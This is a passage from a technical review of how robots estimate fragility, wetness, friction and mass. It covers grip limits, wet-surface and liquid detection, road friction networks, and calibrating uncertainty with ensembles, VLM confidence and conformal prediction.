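where σ = √(σ²(sensor) + σ²(prediction)) is the combined standard deviation and β sets the size of the margin. For the tomato, a σ of 0.3 N and a β of 1 would narrow the range from 0.8–2.6 N to 1.1–2.3 N. Compared with a standard feedback controller, the predictive controller reduced the average force error from 0.25 to 0.08 N for the tomato and from 0.38 to 0.05 N for the silicone block.

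Han used a β of 1 in the experiments, which is a small margin. If the errors are normally distributed and the controller holds the predicted force at the narrowed upper limit, the true force will exceed the original limit about 16% of the time. Han also proves that the force error stays within a bound with a chosen probability, but the proof requires a much larger β. With 2,000 calibration readings and a probability of 90%, β must be at least 540√γ, where γ measures how informative the readings are, so the proof does not cover the experiments unless γ was tiny.

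The margin also leaves out errors in the limits. In a separate tofu trial, the upper limit was about 1.7 N instead of 1.3 N. The lower limit depends on the chosen slip threshold. When Han let the measured force fall 35% below the commanded force before registering a slip, the robot dropped the rock in most attempts.

For soft objects, the upper limit will tend to be too high, because the force falls behind only after the object has started to give way. Han photographed a small dent in the tofu but does not report checking the fruit for bruises later. An object that yields below 1.25 N could be damaged before the software registers contact. The tofu's limit was only slightly higher than that.

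The method is riskier for brittle objects. Because the initial force rises with stiffness, the robot would grip a glass ornament as stiff as the aluminium block with the same initial force, 4.5 N, before testing its strength. That is close to the estimated cracking force of an egg, about 5 N. If the ornament didn't break, the robot would squeeze harder in step 6, and the drop in force it was looking for could come from the glass breaking. Han's test objects included a maple seed and tortilla chips, which are brittle, but no glass or eggs.

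### What to record when the limit is unknown

If a robot has held an object without damaging it, the object's breaking force is above the force the robot used. The entry for Han's rock should therefore be "above 4.3 N", or "above 3.8 N" after allowing for a sensor error of 0.5 N. In one test in *FORGE-plus*, a bottle jammed during assembly and the software stopped pushing at 16.1 N. The bottle's hidden breaking force was 23 N, but from the force reading alone, an engineer could only record "above 16.1 N".

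The record should also include the source of the bound, the place and area of contact, the closing speed, and how and when someone checked for damage. A bound from a soft pad pressed slowly against the side of a cup does not apply to a hard finger on its rim. If someone checked a peach only by eye and right after the grasp, the bound does not rule out bruising.

| Evidence | What to record | Why the true limit could be lower |
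|---|---|---|
| The robot held this object without visible damage | Highest force held, minus the sensor error | Damage may be hidden, or may build up over repeated grasps |
| The robot detected yielding | A force clearly below the reading, and a note that the object may be damaged | Damage started before the robot detected it |
| Someone broke similar objects | Lowest breaking force and the number of objects tested | This object may be weaker than all of them |
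| A simulation predicted the stress | Calculated force and the assumed strength | The object may have flaws that the simulation left out |
| People ranked the object's fragility | The rank, with no force | A rank puts no lower bound on the force |

If there is no evidence about how much force an object can withstand, the entry should be "unknown". Recording the gripper's maximum force instead would lead any program that reads the record to treat the object as strong. A robot can still aim for the smallest force that holds the object, as in the work of Pavlic and colleagues and of Beveridge and Nayar, but even that force may break a very fragile object.

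## Detecting wetness and liquids

A breaking limit recorded for a dry cardboard box no longer applies once the box gets wet. Corrugated cardboard loses around half its stacking strength in very humid air alone. Water also adds mass, and a cotton towel can hold more than its own weight in water.

Water usually lowers friction, as with the wet cup whose coefficient fell by half, but a little water can raise it. A damp finger turns a page more easily than a dry one, and *Subjective wet perception assessment of fabrics with different drying time* notes that water between skin and fabric increases friction or adhesion. So even if a robot detects that an object is wet, it may not be able to determine whether to raise or lower its friction estimate.

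Water also makes electrical contact more dangerous. The human body's resistance can be as high as 100,000 ohms when the skin is dry, but only about 1,000 ohms when it is wet. At 230 volts, this drop in resistance would raise the current through a person from 2.3 to 230 milliamps, and 230 milliamps can stop the heart. A robot that wipes around a socket with a dripping cloth can create this danger even if it grips the cloth securely.

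A robot needs different information depending on where the liquid is. For a wet surface, it mainly needs to know the friction. For a container, it needs to know how much liquid is inside and how the liquid will move. For wet ground, it needs to know whether the ground will support the robot's weight.

### Signs of a wet surface

| Sign | Why water causes it | Dry things that give the same sign | Wet things it can miss |
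|---|---|---|---|
| Darker colour | Water fills the pores, so light travels deeper and the material absorbs more of it | Shadows, stains, new asphalt | Glass, metal and glazed pottery, which have no open pores |
| Shine | A smooth film of water reflects light like a mirror | Varnish, polished stone | Damp cloth |
| Less near-infrared light | Water absorbs strongly at wavelengths near 1,450 and 1,940 nm | Fruit and other things with water inside | Surfaces wet with oil |
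| Polarised reflection | Light reflected at an angle from a smooth film vibrates mostly in one direction | Varnish, glass | Water seen from directly above |
| Electrical change | Water raises capacitance, and dissolved salts make it conduct | Metal | Surfaces wet with oil |
| Fast heat flow | Water carries heat about 23 times as well as the air trapped in dry cloth | Metal, stone | Water at the same temperature as the finger |

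An ordinary camera can pick up only the first two signs. Its chip stops responding at about 1,100 nm, so detecting the strong water bands requires a different detector. At 1,450 nm, a film of water 0.2 mm thick absorbs about 70% of the light over a round trip through the film to the surface below and back. Several companies sell road sensors that use infrared light to distinguish water, ice and snow, but *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (Ojala and Seppänen, 2023) describes such optical sensors as generally too expensive for consumer vehicles.

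A camera with polarising filters can detect reflections from water, but the signal depends on the viewing angle. It is strongest at 53 degrees from the vertical. A camera 1.4 m above the road views the surface at that angle only 1.9 m ahead. Ten metres ahead, only about a quarter of the reflected light is polarised, so the signal is weaker at the distances where a fast vehicle most needs to detect water.

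### Feeling wetness

Nobody has found a receptor for wetness in human skin. People instead infer wetness from cold and touch. According to *Skin wetness perception across body sites in children and adolescents*, they can tell apart amounts of water that differ by as little as 0.04 mL.

Merrick, Rosati and Filingeri (2021), in *Skin wetness detection thresholds and wetness magnitude estimations*, measured how much water it takes for something to feel wet to a fingertip. Eight women rested an index finger on pieces of nappy they could not see, which had absorbed different amounts of salt water. A nappy began to feel wet when it held 24.7 mL of water at 33°C, about skin temperature. Most of that liquid was deep inside the nappy, with the equivalent of a layer about 0.19 mm thick at the surface. Cooler water was easier to feel, with a threshold of 18.7 mL at 29°C and 27.0 mL at 37°C.

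People infer wetness from other sensations, so they can underestimate or overestimate it. Filingeri, Fournet and colleagues (2015), in *Decreasing the tactile interaction between skin, sweat and clothing*, found that people felt less wet when their clothes touched their skin less, even though their skin was just as wet. The review *Thermal illusions for thermal displays* describes the opposite error, in which a combination of temperature and touch makes a person feel wetness that is not there.

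A robot can combine signs in a similar way. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 10% of the cups in a kitchen are wet, and that a camera detects shine on 80% of wet cups and 10% of dry ones. If the camera detects shine on a cup, the probability that the cup is wet rises to 47%. If a warmed fingertip also loses heat quickly, which happens with 70% of wet cups and 15% of dry ones, the probability rises to 81%, provided the errors in the two signs are independent. They are not independent for a polished steel cup, which is shiny and draws heat quickly even when dry.

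The thermal test works only if the fingertip is warmer than the object. *The role of friction on skin wetness perception during dynamic interactions* reports that wetter samples typically draw heat from the skin faster, and a heated robot finger could measure the same effect.

Dedicated wetness sensors for robot hands seem to be rare, but some touch sensors respond to the effects of water. In *Slip Detection and Surface Prediction Through Bio-Inspired Tactile Feedback*, Shepherd, Husbands and colleagues (2023) tested whether the TacTip, a soft dome with a camera inside that tracks markers on its inner surface, could help walking robots recognise the ground. On a dry surface, the average movement of the markers was usually enough to distinguish a push to the left from a push to the right. On a wet surface, the readings for the two directions overlapped too much to tell them apart accurately,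 because a slippery surface slides past the dome without dragging the markers far sideways.

Shepherd and colleagues suggest that this failure could itself help detect water. If a robot expects movement in the sensor and gets none, the surface may be wet. A neural network given several consecutive images classified contact as soft, hard, slippery or absent with about 99% accuracy on new data, although the tests covered only a few surfaces. Grippers may face a related risk, because a robot that detects slip from sideways movement may get its weakest signal from the most slippery objects.

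Water can also make things stick. *A robust single-sensing-element tactile sensor for concurrent pressure and tackiness detection* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingertip sensor that measures both pushing and pulling. A small magnet sits under a soft silicone membrane, above a chip that measures magnetic field. Pressing pushes the magnet towards the chip, and a sticky surface pulls it away as the finger withdraws, so the two forces move the signal in opposite directions. The sensor measures pressures of up to 150 kPa and pulls of up to 33 kPa.

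When Yang and colleagues stuck double-sided tape to a glass bottle, their gripper had trouble placing the bottle in a container, and the sensor detected the pull. The sensor also ranked seven silicone samples correctly by stickiness. The published tests used tapes and silicones, so its response to water is unknown. In theory, a film of water 10 micrometres thick could pull two surfaces together with a pressure of about 14 kPa, which is within the sensor's range. This pull would probably be weaker on the sensor because silicone repels water.

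### Liquid inside a container

A robot can often use a camera to find the liquid level in a clear bottle. With other containers, it can lift the container to measure the total weight, but to calculate the volume of liquid it must also know the weight of the empty container and the density of the liquid. If a bottle weighs 25 g empty and 275 g now, it could hold 250 mL of water or about 270 mL of cooking oil. It could also hold 250 g of sugar, because weight alone does not show whether the contents are liquid.

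A small shake can show this. If the arm moves the container sideways and stops, liquid keeps swinging from side to side, and a force sensor in the wrist can pick up the changing load. In an upright cylinder of radius *R* filled to depth *h*, the slowest sideways swing has a frequency of

*f* = (1/2π) √[(1.84*g*/*R*) tanh(1.84*h*/*R*)]

For a mug with a radius of 4 cm, this gives a sloshing frequency of 2.2 Hz at a depth of 1 cm, 3.3 Hz at 4 cm and 3.4 Hz at 8 cm. A robot can therefore use the frequency to tell a nearly empty mug from a half-full one, but needs the weight to tell a half-full mug from a full one, because the frequency hardly changes between them. A container that doesn't slosh may still hold liquid, since honey barely sloshes and liquid in a sealed bottle filled to the top has no room to move.

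Shaking an open container can spill its contents. When a robot arm accelerates a mug sideways at 2 m/s², the surface of the liquid tilts by about 11.5 degrees and rises 8 mm at one side. Sloshing can raise it further. If the mug might contain hot coffee, weighing it is safer than shaking it.

A robot can use sound to judge how full a vessel is while pouring. The air above the liquid resonates, and the pitch rises as the air column gets shorter. In a tall, straight-sided vessel, the lowest frequency is roughly the speed of sound divided by four times the length of the column. It rises from about 430 Hz with 20 cm of air to 1,700 Hz with 5 cm, so a robot that knows the height of the vessel can estimate when to stop. If the robot taps a glass instead, a fuller glass makes a lower note because the liquid adds mass to the vibrating wall, but the robot needs to know how that glass sounds when empty.

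Some methods of detecting surface water can also detect liquid through a container wall. A capacitance sensor can find the water level behind plastic or glass, but not metal. A thermal camera can often find the level of hot coffee in a thin cup because the wall is warmer where the coffee touches it.

### Slippery roads and floors

*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) divides methods for estimating road friction into two groups. Cause-based methods detect things that affect friction, such as water, ice or surface texture, often with a camera. Effect-based methods calculate friction from the way the vehicle responds to the road.

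Effect-based methods have the same difficulty as a gripper holding an object firmly. A tyre gives little information about the friction limit until it is close to that limit, as Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*. By the time a racing car detects a change in friction from its own motion, it has already deviated from its expected course, according to *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing* (2026). A car with a camera can assess the road ahead, but it has to infer friction from the road's appearance.

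Ojala and Seppänen trained a small network, SIWNet, to estimate how slippery a road is from images taken by a car's windscreen camera. The data set had 4,330 images from 12 days, mostly in winter. For each image, the network estimates a "friction factor" from 0 (most slippery) to 1, with a 90% interval. Its average error was 0.078. The team also scored the intervals, adding penalties for being too wide or missing the true value, so lower scores are better. SIWNet scored 0.482, compared with 0.710 when every estimate had the same margin of error, which suggests the network had learned something about which images were hard to judge.

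Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) found larger errors with roadside cameras in Finland. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, they used 48,791 images and tested their network at camera stations that had supplied no training images. The average error was 0.150, which they call "quite notable". The two studies used different cameras and data, so comparing their errors does not show which network is better. The team had also rebalanced the Finnish images, so common road conditions made up a smaller share of them than of the original recordings.

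The friction factor rescales a sensor reading that runs from 0.09 to 0.82, so an error of 0.150 is about 0.11 on the original scale. If that reading were equal to the friction coefficient, a car travelling at 80 km/h that estimated 0.30 on a road with a true value of 0.19 would calculate a braking distance of 84 m but need 132 m. In reality, the coefficient also depends on the tyres.

The labels for these images came from optical sensors that detect water, ice and snow and convert the result into a grip value, not from measurements of a tyre's grip. In the windscreen study, the sensor pointed at the road under the bumper, about 4.6 m from the nearest part of the road in the image. In the Finnish study, most sensors were close to the camera, but some were up to 1.5 km away. Part of the reported error may therefore come from the labels.

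Even a rough estimate can help. In *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025), a four-legged robot walked from rubber onto a whiteboard covered with cooking oil. It slipped and failed to cross when its controller used a fixed friction value, but stayed upright when the controller adjusted its force limits using friction estimated from camera images. Ojala and Seppänen describe earlier braking tests in which a car stopped in a shorter distance when its anti-lock brakes were adjusted to the road surface recognised by a camera.

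Indoor robots can test the floor by skidding on purpose. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot back and forth over five surfaces and compared the speed of its wheels with the speed of its body. The body took longest to follow the wheels on soap and responded fastest on carpet. A classifier identified the surface with 97.1% balanced accuracy, which weights each surface equally. The team measured body speed with motion-capture cameras, which few workplaces have, and plans to replace them with onboard sensors. The classifier can also choose only among the five surfaces it was trained on, so it would mislabel any other.

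### Ground that cannot support the robot

In August 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, drove into freshly poured concrete in San Francisco, where its front wheels sank and it got stuck. Cruise confirmed that the car "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete" and that the company had recovered it (Mihalascu, 2023, *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*). Autoblog's *Autonomous Cruise taxi drives through road construction site into freshly poured concrete* (2023) reported no injuries and quoted a city spokeswoman as saying that Cruise would have to pay for repaving.

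The usual explanation for why a driverless Cruise car drove into wet concrete in San Francisco is that it mistook the concrete for a road. That explanation came from Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, not from an investigation. Digital Trends asked Cruise how the car had ended up there, but its article, *An autonomous car in San Francisco got stuck in wet concrete*, does not include a reply. Harvey may be right, but Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) reports that cones marked the site and workers with flags stood at each end of the block. The car may therefore have failed to recognise that the road was closed, regardless of how its software classified the concrete.

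Wet concrete can be as flat and grey as a finished road, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, would show a level surface in both cases. A car tyre presses on the ground with roughly 200 kPa, far more than the few kilopascals or less at which fresh concrete begins to flow. A light robot could press on the ground with a foot before stepping on it, but a car has no easy way to do this and has to rely on cones, barriers and other signs of construction.

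Flooded roads are difficult for a similar reason, and they led another robotaxi company, Waymo, to issue a recall. A camera can see the surface of muddy water, but not how deep it is. Still water has a level surface, so a vehicle with an accurate height map of the road can estimate the depth from the location of the water's edge. If the water begins where the map gives a height of 12.4 m, and the lowest part of the road is at 11.9 m, the water at the lowest part is about 0.5 m deep, unless the road has washed away since it was mapped.

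### Why a model trained on dry objects can be confidently wrong

A classifier trained only on dry surfaces cannot output "wet". It scores each surface it was trained on and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using the same formula that Beveridge and Nayar used to weight their candidates. Suppose a photograph of wet, worn asphalt gets scores of 6 for new asphalt, 2 for worn asphalt and 1 for concrete. The classifier would give new asphalt a probability of 98%. That figure compares only the three options and leaves out the possibility that none is right. The error is also dangerous because it can lead the robot to overestimate friction. Water darkens worn asphalt and makes it look more like new asphalt, which may have a high friction value in the training data.

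A network that estimates friction as a number has the same problem. *Estimating friction coefficient using generative modelling* (2023) describes a system trained only on friction data from dry asphalt, because the public image collection it used had no category for wet asphalt. Such a system could be accurate on dry roads without having learned to lower its estimate in the rain. PhysVGGT learned from catalogue photographs and one friction value per material, so it has had little opportunity to learn that a wet glass is more slippery than a dry one.

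An interval around a friction estimate can still miss the true value if the training data lacked similar surfaces. SIWNet learned how wide to make its intervals from its errors on training images, which included snow, ice and water. A similar network trained only on dry roads with friction coefficients between 0.7 and 0.9 could learn to give narrow intervals, such as 0.75 to 0.85, and might give the same interval for a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4.

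Wet examples in the training data can reduce this problem. RoadSaW, a public dataset, contains images of asphalt, cobblestone and concrete roads, each labelled as dry, damp, wet or very wet. But a network trained on images of surfaces wet with water may classify a floor covered with clear oil as dry.

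## Attaching a trustworthy uncertainty to an estimate

Software can get the uncertainty of an estimate from a network that predicts its own error, from disagreement between several networks, from many views of the same object, or from the uncertainty a VLM includes in its answer. Each method can produce an uncertainty that is far too small, so an engineer has to check its calibration on objects whose properties have been measured.

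A log scale suits these uncertainties because mass, friction and stiffness are always positive. If a robot estimates a mass at 0.20 kg with a standard deviation of 0.15 kg and assumes a normal distribution, it assigns a 9% chance to a negative mass. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026), which combines VLM guesses with touch in simulation, lists this flaw among its limitations. On a log scale, a standard deviation of 0.6 means that about two thirds of true values lie within a factor of 1.8 of the estimate.

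### A network that predicts its own error

A network can output a standard deviation, *s*, along with its prediction, *p*. If *y* is the true value, training minimises

ln *s* + (*y* − *p*)² / (2*s*²)

A large *s* shrinks the second term but raises the first, so the best *s* matches the typical error on similar training examples. If the network is usually wrong by 0.1 on bolts and 0.8 on milk cartons, it learns to output roughly those values for *s*.

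This figure mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the observation. Training on more photographs will not reduce it for a closed milk carton, because the contents stay hidden.

As with road friction, a network that learns *s* from its training errors may output a small *s* for an unfamiliar object. This error comes from the model's limited knowledge, a source of uncertainty that researchers call epistemic.

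### Several networks that disagree

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers often train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar objects and diverge on unfamiliar ones. If each of *M* networks outputs an estimate θᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and θ̄ is the average estimate, the total variance is

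(1/*M*) Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)² + (1/*M*) Σσᵢ²

The first term is the epistemic part and the second is the aleatoric part. Suppose three networks estimate the logarithm of a mass as −1.8, −1.6 and −1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The epistemic variance is 0.027 and the aleatoric variance is 0.09, so the total standard deviation is 0.34, which corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in the mass.

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every network learned from a table with one friction value for rubber, they will all estimate roughly that value for a worn, polished rubber mat, and their agreement will make the estimate look reliable.

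### Adding up evidence from several views

*PhysGS* combines GPT-5's answers about many photographs of an object. For each part in each view, GPT-5 names one or more possible materials, estimates the property and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The software adds each confidence to a running total for that material and keeps a weighted average of the property values. The result can have several peaks. For example, a black-painted cart might have a 60% chance of being steel and a 40% chance of being plastic, each with its own density, which describes the cart better than a single average density.

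The software calculates the epistemic variance by dividing the aleatoric variance by κ, the amount of evidence so far. Each answer adds its confidence to κ. If κ starts at 1, twenty answers with a confidence of 0.9 each raise it to 19, so the epistemic variance becomes one nineteenth of the aleatoric variance. The aleatoric variance also shrinks when the answers agree.

This calculation treats each view as independent evidence. But twenty photographs of the painted cart all show the same paint, so GPT-5 may make the same mistake in every photograph, and the calculated confidence in the wrong answer will rise with each one.

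*PhysGS* describes its uncertainties as calibrated but does not report how often they contained the true value. Its evidence is that, in a set of outdoor scenes, uncertainty was higher where the software had trouble telling materials apart. On 100 objects used for tuning, combining the views reduced the average mass error from 9.7 to 9.2 kg but raised the log error from 0.770 to 0.827. On the 100 test objects, the log error was 0.999, equivalent to a factor of 2.7, compared with 0.771 for NeRF2Physics.

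### Asking a VLM how sure it is

A VLM can give an error margin with its estimate, but language models tend to make these margins too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini for 99% intervals instead of 90% intervals raised its coverage only from 63% to 64%.

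Those were small models from 2024 and 2025, but the intervals from larger and newer models also miss the answer too often. On the forecasting questions in *QuantSightBench* (2026), 90% intervals from Gemini 3.1 Pro contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those from GPT-5.4 75.3%. Even wide ranges can miss. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models could predict the performance of algorithms. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the algorithms' own confidence intervals, yet GPT-5's ranges had only 15.4% coverage. None of these tests involved the weight or friction of an object, so an engineer would have to measure coverage on the objects the robot handles.

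Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports reducing the average gap between the two from 0.421 to 0.098 on Qwen3-VL models. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that when researchers varied parts of a model's written reasoning, its confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64 to 73% of cases before such training and 70 to 79% after it. A confidence score could therefore match a model's average accuracy without showing which of its answers are wrong.

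The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can be more informative than the confidence it states. In the tests by Epstein and colleagues, using these probabilities raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage at the 90% level from 63% to 85%. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) draws a similar contrast between internal and stated confidence in two small VLMs. Many commercial models give users little or no access to these probabilities.

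### Combining a VLM's guess with evidence from pushing

*Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used both an ensemble and a VLM's stated error to control a real robot. The robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. The team attached a 143 g metal weight near the top or bottom of the T, which moved the centre of mass and changed how the block turned.

1. In simulation, a policy learned to push the block while receiving its true centre of mass. It then practised with noisy values so that it could tolerate errors.
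2. The team froze the policy and trained ten networks to estimate the centre of mass from the last ten steps of a push. Each network also output a variance.
3. GPT-5 estimated the real block's centre of mass from photographs and stated a standard deviation with each answer. The team averaged the estimates and the stated deviations.
4. During the push, the software combined GPT-5's estimate with the ensemble's and passed the result to the policy.

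The last step used inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller variance:

fused estimate = (θ₁/σ₁² + θ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

When the arm lost contact with the block, the ensemble's uncertainty rose and GPT-5's estimate counted for more.

The table shows how often the block ended up within 3 cm and 20 degrees of the target. Each method had 21 attempts with the weight at the top and 24 with it at the bottom.

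| What the policy knew about the centre of mass | Weight at top | Weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 90.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 and ensemble combined | 57.1% | 100% |
| Nothing, but it had trained on many weight positions | 23.8% | 79.2% |
| Ensemble's estimate only | 14.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5's estimate only | 4.8% | 91.7% |

With the weight at the bottom, GPT-5's estimate was nearly enough by itself. With the weight at the top, neither source worked well alone, but the combination succeeded in 12 of 21 attempts. The robot also pushed a hammer to the target in all 15 attempts, with or without the estimates. The average time was 78 seconds with the estimates and 91 seconds without them, but the times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Both tasks involved one property along one axis, and motion-capture cameras tracked the objects.

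The answers from GPT-5 also show why consistency is a poor measure of accuracy. With the weight at the top, the true centre of mass was about 6 cm above the block's geometric centre. GPT-5 gave five answers for each of five photographs, and the 25 answers averaged 4.0 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.9 cm. If their errors had been independent, the average would have had a standard error of 0.18 cm, less than a tenth of its actual error of about 2 cm. But many of the answers probably shared the same mistakes. In one response, GPT-5 placed the centre of mass of the bare plastic block at 2.0 cm instead of 3.4 cm, which lowered its final answer.

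Wang and colleagues therefore used the standard deviation stated in GPT-5's answers, which averaged 1.4 cm, instead of the spread of those answers. The stated value was closer to the actual error of 2 cm, but one block is not enough to show that GPT-5's stated standard deviations are calibrated.

The team also replaced GPT-5's estimate with values that were up to 8 cm wrong. The combined system still succeeded in 8 to 10 of 12 attempts, whereas a policy that relied on the supplied value alone fell from nine successes to four. For each wrong value, however, the team set the stated standard deviation equal to the error. The test therefore shows that the system can cope with a bad estimate when the stated uncertainty reflects the size of the error, but it did not cover stated uncertainties that were too small.

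### When an overconfident estimate wins

Inverse-variance weighting gives the most precise combination of two estimates if both are right on average, their errors are independent and their stated variances are correct. It can do badly if one of the stated variances is too small.

Suppose a robot estimates a cup's mass as 0.20 kg from a camera image, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale, and as 0.40 kg from a short lift, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The camera estimate's standard deviation is too small. A realistic value would be at least 0.6, since even PhysVGGT had an average log error of 0.574.

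| | Sight states 0.1 | Sight states 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight given to sight | 80% | 10% |
| Share of the weight given to lifting | 20% | 90% |
| Fused mass | 0.23 kg | 0.37 kg |
| 90% interval | 0.20 to 0.27 kg | 0.27 to 0.51 kg |

To get the first result, the software averages the logarithms −1.61 and −0.92 with weights of 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/0.2² = 25. The average is −1.47, and its exponential gives a mass of 0.23 kg. If the cup really weighs 0.40 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot needs 3.9 N per finger to hold it but calculates only 2.3 N. Fusion also makes the error harder to notice, because the interval is narrower than either source would give alone and excludes the true mass.

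The software could have caught the error by comparing the two estimates before combining them. They differ by ln 2, or 0.69. If both stated uncertainties were right, the difference would have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22, and a gap this large would occur only about once in 500 objects. If the uncertainty for sight is 0.6 instead of 0.1, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 0.63 and the gap is unremarkable. A robot that finds such a conflict should repeat the lift or widen both uncertainties instead of averaging the estimates.

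### Setting a bound from measured objects

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on measured objects to set a bound that is guaranteed to hold, on average, for at least a chosen fraction of new objects. It works with any source of estimates, including a VLM. The procedure below is for a robot that must not underestimate mass.

1. Weigh *n* objects that the model has not trained on and that resemble those the robot will handle.
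2. Have the model estimate each mass, and calculate the score ln(true mass / estimated mass). Keep the sign, because only underestimates matter for an upper bound.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one ranked ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new object, multiply the estimated mass by the exponential of that score.

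With 99 objects and 95% coverage, the rank is ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the engineer uses the 95th score. If that score is 0.9, the multiplier is 2.46, and an estimate of 0.20 kg gives an upper bound of 0.49 kg. For friction, the robot needs a lower bound, so the score is ln(estimated friction / true friction) and the robot divides its estimate by the multiplier.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new object could equally well have been any of the calibration objects. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th calibration score. The argument doesn't require an accurate model or normally distributed errors, though a poor model gets a larger multiplier.

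With 18 objects, 95% coverage requires the 19th-lowest score, but there are only 18 scores, so no finite bound exists. With 19 objects, the engineer uses the highest score, for the same reason as with the 19 broken cups. A 99% bound needs at least 99 objects.

The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. About nine in ten sets of 99 objects will give a true coverage between about 91% and 98%. An engineer who wants to be 90% confident that coverage is at least 95% can measure 45 objects and use the highest score as the threshold.

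Choosing a grip force requires bounds on both mass and friction. If each bound is correct 95% of the time, both may be correct as little as 90% of the time. A simpler solution is to measure the least force that holds each calibration object and use ln(measured force / calculated force) as the score. This gives a single bound on force and accounts for errors that occur together, as when a cold can is both full and wet.

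Conformal prediction can also correct the range that a VLM states. The score is then how far the true value falls outside the range, or a negative number if it falls inside. The software moves both ends of the range outwards by the chosen score. Epstein and colleagues did this for their estimation questions and raised the coverage of the 99% intervals to about 99%.

### Good average coverage can hide a dangerous group

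Suppose 90% of a robot's objects are plastic and 10% are glass. If the bound holds for 99% of the plastic objects but only 59% of the glass ones, overall coverage is still 95%. The robot would meet the guarantee while underestimating the mass of about two in five glass objects. Overall coverage can hide poor coverage of wet items in the same way.

One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (Marques, Popov and Berenson, 2026) used separate bounds for a robot's predicted movements with and without obstacle contact. In simulations of a marble labyrinth and a peg-insertion task, coverage reached the target both in and out of contact. The success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than with the best alternative.

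Every group needs its own measured objects, at least 19 for a 95% bound and many more for a precise one. *CompCPZ* (2026), which calibrates each family of robot actions separately, gives a sufficient number of examples per family:

*n* ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ρ²)

Here ρ is the acceptable error in the coverage and β is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 examples in each family.

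The robot also has to know which group an object belongs to. If its camera mistakes some glasses for plastic, the engineer should group the calibration objects by the camera's label, not their true material. The plastic group will then include some misidentified glasses, as it will when the robot is in use, but its coverage will again be an average over both materials.

The engineer can also adjust the margin for each object. To do this, they divide each log error by the network's predicted standard deviation before ranking the scores, then multiply the chosen score by the standard deviation predicted for the new object. Milk cartons would get wider bounds than bolts if the network is less certain about them. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to make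 a similar adjustment, which made the intervals for object detection 46 to 54% narrower at 90% coverage. The guarantee is still an average over all objects, so the bounds could miss the true value too often for glass ones.

### Many grasps of few objects

A large calibration set may contain little independent evidence. Liu and colleagues recorded 1,800 grasps of only 60 objects. If an engineer treated every grasp as a separate example, the bound would apply to new grasps of those 60 objects, not to new objects.

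An error margin that suits familiar objects can be too narrow for new ones. For new grasps of familiar objects, 97% of the network's stiffness estimates were within 20% of the measured value, so a 20% margin would seem generous. When the network had trained on only one object of each kind, its average error on new objects was 16.8%. If those errors were roughly normally distributed, the same margin would cover only about two thirds of the estimates.

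A model also tends to make similar errors on objects of the same kind. If it underestimates one ceramic mug, it will probably underestimate the next, so testing it on 99 mugs shows little about how it will do on vases. If a robot will encounter new kinds of object, it is safer to choose one object at random from each of many kinds and use only that object's score. With this method, the 270 fruits and vegetables in the Squash data set provide 52 scores.

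### When the objects or the software change

The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, when the objects or conditions in use differ from those in calibration. For example, a bound calibrated on dry cups does not apply to wet ones, and one calibrated on a supermarket's old packaging may not apply to its new packaging.

A change in the software can have the same effect. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated language models under some run-time settings and tested them under others. Qwen2.5-1.5B's coverage on multiple-choice questions fell short of the 70% target by 21 percentage points on average and 29 at worst. An engineer who uses a VLM should therefore record its version and settings with the calibration, and recalibrate if either changes.

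The robot's own choices can also cause a shift. Suppose ten boxes each weigh 1 kg, the camera's errors are independent, and each box has a valid 95% upper bound on its mass. If the robot lifts the box that looks lightest, it lifts the one whose mass it has underestimated most. The bound for that box fails if any of the ten bounds fails, which happens about 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% of the time. Coverage for the box the robot lifts is only about 60%.

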